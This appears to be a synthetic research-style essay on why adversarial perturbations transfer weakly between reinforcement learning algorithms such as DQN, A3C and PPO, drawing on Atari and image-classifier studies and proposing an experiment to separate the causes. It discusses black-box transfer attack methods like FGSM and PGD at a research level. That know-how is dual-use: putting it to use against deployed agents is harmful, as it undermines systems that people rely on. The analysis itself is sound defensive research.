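In the 2017 Atari experiments, perturbations did less harm to policies trained with another algorithm than to policies from another run of the same algorithm. It is less clear that transfer weakens more between algorithm families than within one. In Pong, for instance, He's group found that perturbations computed from an A2C policy harmed a DQN policy and an A3C policy about equally. There are still several reasons to expect weaker transfer between families. The target policy may be more robust to perturbations in general. The algorithms may have different objectives or learn from different experience, the networks may rely on different features, or the source policy's gradients may be misleading. Any of these would leave the target with a higher score, so the cause can't be identified from the score alone.

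### Some targets are harder to fool

Huang and colleagues found that A3C and TRPO policies were more robust to white-box attacks than DQN policies. A more robust target also loses less performance to a transferred perturbation, even one that transfers perfectly. If robustness fully explains the difference in transfer, that difference should disappear when we divide the performance loss from the transferred perturbation by the loss from a white-box attack on the same target.

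Suppose an attacker computes perturbations on a DQN policy in Pong and tests them on another DQN policy and on two A3C policies. All three targets normally score 20. The table shows how many points each target loses. The last column is the ratio of the two attacks' losses after subtracting the loss caused by noise from each.

| Target | Noise | Transferred | White-box | Share of white-box advantage kept |
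|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4 | 28 | 36 | 24/32 = 75% |
| A3C, policy 1 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 12/16 = 75% |
| A3C, policy 2 | 2 | 14 | 34 | 12/32 = 38% |

Both A3C policies lose half as many points to the transferred perturbation as the DQN policy does, but for different reasons. Policy 1 also loses half as many points to a white-box attack, so it is more robust, and the perturbation transfers to it just as well as to the DQN policy. Policy 2 loses almost as many points to a white-box attack as the DQN policy, so its smaller loss under the transferred perturbation shows that transfer is much weaker.

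In the linear account, this division cancels the length of the target's gradient and leaves the cosine between the two gradients. This helps because gradient lengths are hard to compare across algorithms. A DQN's gradient measures changes in expected return and an A3C policy's measures changes in log-probability, so one may be longer only because the units differ. Demontis and colleagues advise comparing gradient lengths only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, whereas the cosine describes a pair of models and has no such restriction.

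Other studies also suggest that transfer depends on how robust the target is. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found that images perturbed using one image classifier tended to transfer better to another when the target classifier had a larger input gradient at those images, whichever attack had produced them. In Atari games, Such and colleagues added increasing noise to the observations of agents trained with seven algorithms. Agents whose networks output a policy directly lost a smaller share of their score than value-based agents did. But the value-based agents scored higher before noise was added, so the difference may come from how well they played.

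Differences in the target algorithms' resistance to attack cannot explain the main 2017 result, though, because those comparisons kept the target algorithm fixed. An A3C policy's resistance applies equally to perturbations from A3C and from DQN, yet perturbations from other algorithms generally did less harm than those from the target's own algorithm.

### Action values and action probabilities

DQN learns a value for every action, while A3C, TRPO and PPO learn a probability for each. This difference can change the direction of an FGSM perturbation even if the networks have learned similar features.

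The loss gradient given earlier for DQN has the same form for a policy network. If z(b) is the score for action b (a Q-value or the number that enters the softmax), p(b) its softmax probability and a* the preferred action, the gradient can be written as

∇ₓJ = Σ p(b) · (∇ₓz(b) − ∇ₓz(a*)),

where the sum runs over all the other actions. Each alternative pulls the perturbation in its own direction, with a weight of p(b).

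In a confident policy network, the runner-up usually has most of this weight. If the scores for Pong's six actions are 5, 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0, for example, the runner-up has 83% of the weight shared among the five alternatives. A DQN might instead assign the same actions Q-values of 0.50, 0.48, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45. Huang's group applied a softmax to Q-values without rescaling them, which makes such small gaps almost disappear. The runner-up would then get only about 20% of the weight, barely more than each of the other four. FGSM therefore pushes the policy network mainly towards the runner-up, but it pushes the DQN away from its preferred action without strongly favouring any alternative.

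The values of the less preferred actions may also vary more between networks, as Ostrovski and colleagues noticed informally in their pairs of DQNs. An attacker could avoid both problems by using the same loss on every network, such as the margin between the preferred action and the runner-up. If this improved transfer between DQN and A3C, part of the weakness would have come from the attack rather than the policies.

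The softmax also affects the gradient's length. The weights in the formula add up to 1 − p(a*), so when a policy gives its preferred action a probability of 99%, the weights on the differences total only 0.01. This shrinking of the gradient, called saturation, doesn't directly weaken FGSM, because the attack uses only the gradient's signs or rescales it to the full budget. But the gradient can lose its direction too if p(a*) is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once the preferred action's score leads by about 18. A3C and SAC discourage such extreme probabilities by rewarding randomness in the policy during training.

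How the target chooses its action also affects transfer. Suppose a policy gives its best action a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative 0.1. A perturbation that halves the gap between their scores lowers the 0.9 to 0.75. A policy that samples its actions then errs two and a half times as often, while a greedy policy, which always takes the more probable action, behaves as before. If a larger perturbation makes the wrong action slightly more probable, the greedy policy always errs and the sampling policy errs just over half the time. Two targets with the same gradients can therefore lose different numbers of points. Running the A3C policy greedily, like the DQN, would remove this difference.

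### Proxies that never learned to play

Inkawhich and colleagues tested whether different objectives prevent transfer. If they do, a perturbation computed on a network that predicts video frames should fail against an agent that plays the game. Besides the imitator, which predicts the target's actions, they trained two other proxy models on recordings of the target's play.

- The assessor predicts the discounted return from the current observation. Its perturbations lower that prediction.
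- The psychic predicts the next frame without knowing which action the target will take.

Neither the psychic nor the assessor outputs actions or action values, and the psychic has no information about rewards. Perturbations computed on either one still lowered the scores of the noise-hardened DQN and PPO agents. The assessor generally needed a larger perturbation budget to match the imitator and the surrogate agent. The psychic generally did worse than those two, except in Breakout, where it was roughly as good.

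Perturbations can therefore transfer between models with different objectives. The difference may still weaken transfer, since the proxies with the least similar tasks were generally the least effective. Inkawhich's group suggests that the assessor was also weak because rewards in these games are sparse and variable, which makes the exact return hard to predict, and a model that predicts badly may also be a poor source of perturbations. They attribute the psychic's success in Breakout to the game's predictability. In Breakout, almost everything that changes on the screen follows from the ball and the player's paddle, whereas in Pong the opponent's paddle also moves. Predicting the next frame in Breakout therefore comes close to predicting the action.

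Maps of the pixels that matter most to each model support the idea that the task shapes the features. In Seaquest, the surrogate's map was very similar to the target's, and the imitator's was the closest among the proxies. The assessor depended less on the player's submarine and more on the objects around it that could bring future rewards. The psychic depended on anything that moved. Inkawhich's group describes the same general ranking of proxies for DQN and PPO, although one might expect the assessor, which estimates returns, to transfer better to DQN.

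All of the proxies learned from the target's own play, but a DQN used to attack a PPO policy would not have. The experiment therefore shows how much a different objective can weaken transfer when the training experience is the same, but not how much transfer weakens when both the objective and the experience differ.

### Replayed and fresh experience

DQN trains on replayed experience, while A3C, TRPO and PPO train on fresh experience, so networks from different families may represent the game differently. If this weakens transfer, perturbations should transfer better between algorithms that learn from the same data, and a value-based method without replay should behave more like PPO than like DQN.

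Agents trained with different algorithms do end up in different states. Such and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise an algorithm from its agents' frames, and their average F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall with a maximum of 1) ranged from 0.73 in Atlantis to 0.96 in games such as Amidar and Zaxxon. The classifiers may have scored this well partly by recognising individual agents, since the researchers tested them on a fifth of the collected frames and not on frames from newly trained agents.

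However, two policies that visit different states may still respond similarly to the same observation. Perturbations computed on the imitator, which learned from the target's own states, transferred no better than those computed on the surrogate.

In behaviour cloning, every algorithm learns from the same demonstrations, which removes the difference in experience. If that difference were the main obstacle, perturbations should transfer well between these algorithms. The results in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* are mixed. Under a perturbation computed on vanilla BC, VQ-BET still lifted a cube in 99% of attempts and moved a can in 91%, but fitted a square nut in only 47%. Transfer between algorithms can evidently be weak even when the training data are identical, although these policies also differ in architecture.

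### Different features for the same game

Networks trained with different algorithms may also represent observations differently. In *An Atari Model Zoo*, the first-layer filters of DQN, its variants and A2C often had a spatial structure resembling edge detectors, and they usually gave more weight to the current frame than to earlier ones. Agents trained by evolutionary methods, which change the weights by trial and error instead of using gradients, had less regular filters that did not favour the current frame. The first layers of the value-based agents (DQN and its variants) and the policy-gradient agent (A2C) therefore look fairly similar.

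The differences seem to appear deeper in the network. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared DQN and PPO on a maze. The networks had the same architecture up to the output layer, received the same images, and both solved the task. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between each network's internal activations for every pair of positions in the maze, and looked at two kinds of pairs.

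The maze is symmetric, so some positions present the same problem with left and right exchanged and have the same value. DQN had similar activations for these equivalent positions. PPO had similar activations for positions with the same best action, such as "go up", which may be at quite different distances from the goal.

The overlap between the two groups is too small to explain this. Of all pairs, 2.4% were equivalent and 30% shared a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were also equivalent.

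To separate the effect of the objective from that of the experience, Halvagal and colleagues then trained a third agent with Deep SARSA(n), which learns action values like DQN but uses fresh experience from its current policy like PPO. They used a smaller maze and added rewards for moving closer to the goal to make this agent learn reliably, and they retrained the other two agents on the same maze. The SARSA agent's activations followed DQN's pattern. In this maze, at least, the objective influenced the features more than replay did.

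The same contrast was weaker in Pong. In DQN agents, activations for a screen and its mirror image were only slightly more similar than those for random pairs of screens. PPO's grouping by action appeared only in the later layers and was strongest at the output. Since a perturbation passes through the early layers before reaching these, this may help explain why the same perturbation can work on both kinds of policy.

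Halvagal and colleagues' result is only indirect evidence about transfer, because they did not compute input gradients or test perturbations. Two networks can have different internal activations and still respond to the same pixels, as Gupta and colleagues pointed out for classifiers. Someone would still have to check whether pairs of policies with similar activations also have better-aligned gradients.

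### When the source gives misleading gradients

A source network may have the same weaknesses as the target but give an attacker poor directions for finding them. Perturbations computed on it would then be weak against every policy, including the source. If this explains the weaker transfer, some sources should produce weaker perturbations than others, by about the same amount for every target.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) reports such a pattern in image classifiers. The researchers trained networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, some by supervised learning and some by reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning version, the observation is an image, the action is a guess at its class, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. They also trained a version of each network with adversarial training,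 which includes perturbed images in the training data.

They computed perturbations on each network with projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack, with each perturbation's ℓ2 norm limited to 7. The table shows each target's accuracy in classifying the perturbed images. All targets were six-layer convolutional networks. SL stands for supervised learning, RL for reinforcement learning and AT for adversarial training.

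| Target | SL source | SL + AT source | RL source | RL + AT source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL | 5.8% | 7.2% | 48.5% | 43.2% |
| SL + AT | 9.5% | 5.7% | 50.1% | 44.9% |
| RL | 8.3% | 7.9% | 48.8% | 42.7% |
| RL + AT | 30.9% | 22.6% | 54.3% | 46.9% |

Perturbations from supervised sources mostly reduced target accuracy from around 90% to below 10%, while those from reinforcement-trained sources left every target above 40%.

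The perturbations from the reinforcement learning source were weak even against that source. They harmed it (48.8%) about as much as they harmed the supervised learning target (48.5%), so they lost almost nothing in transfer. Their small effect on the target is therefore not evidence of weak transfer from reinforcement learning to supervised learning.

More effective perturbations existed within the same limits. In a separate test with an ℓ2 limit of 3.5, PGD left the RL network with 65.5% accuracy. When Zou and colleagues instead limited the change to each value to 16/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 4.2%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each of them by 16/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 3.48. Every perturbation available to the second attack was therefore also available to the first, but the first attack did not find the more effective ones.

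The RL network's apparent advantage over the supervised network also nearly disappeared under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks. Under one of these attacks, accuracy was 16.7% for the RL network and 15.4% for the supervised one. When the limit applied to the change in each input value, the gap under ordinary PGD never exceeded four percentage points.

Measuring transfer as a share of white-box accuracy loss can be misleading when the white-box attack is weak. The RL network normally classified 88.5% of images correctly. Perturbations made with its own gradients lowered its accuracy by about 40 percentage points, but those from the supervised network lowered it by 80. Dividing the second loss by the first would give a transfer rate of 200%. A rate well above 100% is a sign that the white-box attack was too weak, and the divisor should be the greatest loss that any attack of the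 same size has caused.

#### Why the gradients were misleading

Zou's group attributes the weaker transfer to the RL network's gradients, which were smaller and changed direction more from step to step. The cosine between consecutive gradients during an attack was about 0.8 for the supervised network but fell to around −0.2 for the RL network, so one step partly undid the previous one.

Unstable gradient direction is probably a more important reason than short gradients, because PGD rescales every step to the same length, however short the gradient. Short gradients can even accompany good transfer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) adjusted source classifiers to agree more closely with another model. Their gradients became shorter and their loss surfaces smoother, and their perturbations transferred better.

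#### Does this happen in game-playing agents?

The classifier comparison is a narrower test of reinforcement learning than it sounds. There is no sequence of states, and both kinds of network learn from the same images. The training loss for a guess a on image x with correct class y is

−log π(a | x) if a = y, and 0 otherwise.

A wrong guess has no effect, and a correct one gives the usual supervised loss. Reinforcement training therefore differs from supervised training in how often each image contributes, which depends on the network's chance of guessing correctly and on the half of all guesses that were random. The reinforcement networks also trained for 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100, which might itself have changed the gradients. Both networks output class probabilities, so the experiment doesn't compare action values with probabilities, which is the main difference between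 DQN and PPO.

The pattern also depended on the architecture. The table shows the target's accuracy when the source and target had the same architecture but different training.

| Architecture | SL source, RL target | RL source, SL target |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 7.3% | 34.8% |
| Six-layer network | 8.3% | 48.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 66.9% | 81.1% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 67.7% | 65.5% |

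Supervised sources were better in the first three rows, but the pretrained ResNet-18 showed almost no difference. Pretraining gives both networks the same starting weights, which may have made their gradients more alike.

Policy-gradient agents generally do not seem to have such misleading gradients. In Pong, white-box FGSM attacks by He's group ruined A3C, TRPO and PPO policies with a single gradient step. Huang's group found that white-box attacks generally did more harm than transferred ones, the opposite of what happened to Zou's RL network. If an A3C policy's gradients were badly misleading, perturbations computed from a DQN might have harmed it more than those computed from the policy itself.

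Misleading gradients could still help explain why some sources did worse than others in *ARB4WM* and in the study that Wu and colleagues describe, but neither result comes with measurements of how stable the sources' gradients were.

### Do robust models make better sources?

How a source model is trained can also make its perturbations more effective against other models. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) computed perturbations on four small image-classifier architectures, using both ordinary and adversarially trained versions, and tested them on eight larger architectures with 2,000 images. The table shows the targets' average accuracy.

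| Source | Robust target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Perturbations from robust sources did more harm than those from ordinary sources, by 35 percentage points against robust targets but only about 6 points against ordinary ones. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained might therefore gain a lot or a little from using a robust source. Results for the two kinds of target aren't directly comparable, because adversarial training lowers a classifier's accuracy on normal images.

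Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the classifiers use. In a picture of an ostrich, the robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Perturbations that disrupt the animal's shape are likely to affect any good classifier, but those that disrupt fine texture may affect only networks that use the same texture.

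Zou's results only partly agree. On the six-layer network, adversarial training made the RL source's perturbations transfer somewhat better, lowering the targets' accuracy by a further 5 to 7 percentage points. On the ResNet-18 without pretraining, it made them transfer worse to the SL target, whose accuracy rose from 81% to 90%.

For game-playing agents, the closest evidence comes from *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), which compared ordinary double DQN policies with SA-DDQN policies trained to resist perturbations. The smallest perturbations that changed an SA-DDQN policy's action tended to have broader, smoother patterns than those that changed an ordinary policy's action. This suggests that robust training changes which patterns an agent is sensitive to, as it does in classifiers.

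But robust training did not clearly make the agents focus on the important parts of the game. Korkmaz set each pixel to zero in turn and measured how much worse the policy's chosen action became, according to its own Q-values. In Freeway, the ordinary policy was most sensitive around the area where the agent moves, while the SA-DDQN policy's sensitive pixels formed a regular grid. In RoadRunner, even the ordinary policy was sensitive to a part of the screen that the agent cannot reach. The explanation that Awad's group gives for classifiers may therefore not apply to agents, but this remains untested in Korkmaz's transfer experiments, which did not use an SA-DDQN policy as the source.

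### An experiment that would separate the explanations

DQN differs from A3C and PPO in both its training objective and the experience it learns from, so comparing them can't show which difference weakens transfer. Either could do so by leading the policies to learn different features, so a difference in features is not necessarily a separate explanation. Adding two more algorithms to the comparison would separate the effect of the objective from that of the experience.

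| | Reuses old experience | Uses only fresh experience |
|---|---|---|
| Learns action values | DQN | Deep SARSA(n) |
| Learns a policy | ACER | A2C |

All four would need the same architecture up to the output, the same game and the same input format, with at least five training runs each and similar scores when not under attack. The attacker would use the same margin loss on every source, and every target would choose its actions greedily. For each pair of policies, the researchers would measure how much of its white-box advantage over noise the perturbation kept, as a share. They would also measure the cosine similarity between the two policies' gradients on a common set of observations.

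If the objective matters most, perturbations from A2C should transfer better to ACER than to Deep SARSA(n), while if experience matters most, they should transfer better to Deep SARSA(n). If the source's gradients explain the weak transfer, perturbations from that source should be weak on every target, including the source itself, and a stronger attack should make them more effective. A difference caused only by how well the target resists perturbations should disappear from the normalised results.

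ACER and A2C differ in more than their use of old experience, so the columns would not be perfectly matched. A further test could remove the difference in training method by using supervised learning to train one new network to copy a DQN policy's actions and another to copy an A2C policy's, both on the same observations. If perturbations transferred well between the copies but poorly between the originals, the weak transfer would be due to how the originals were trained, not to differences in how they play.
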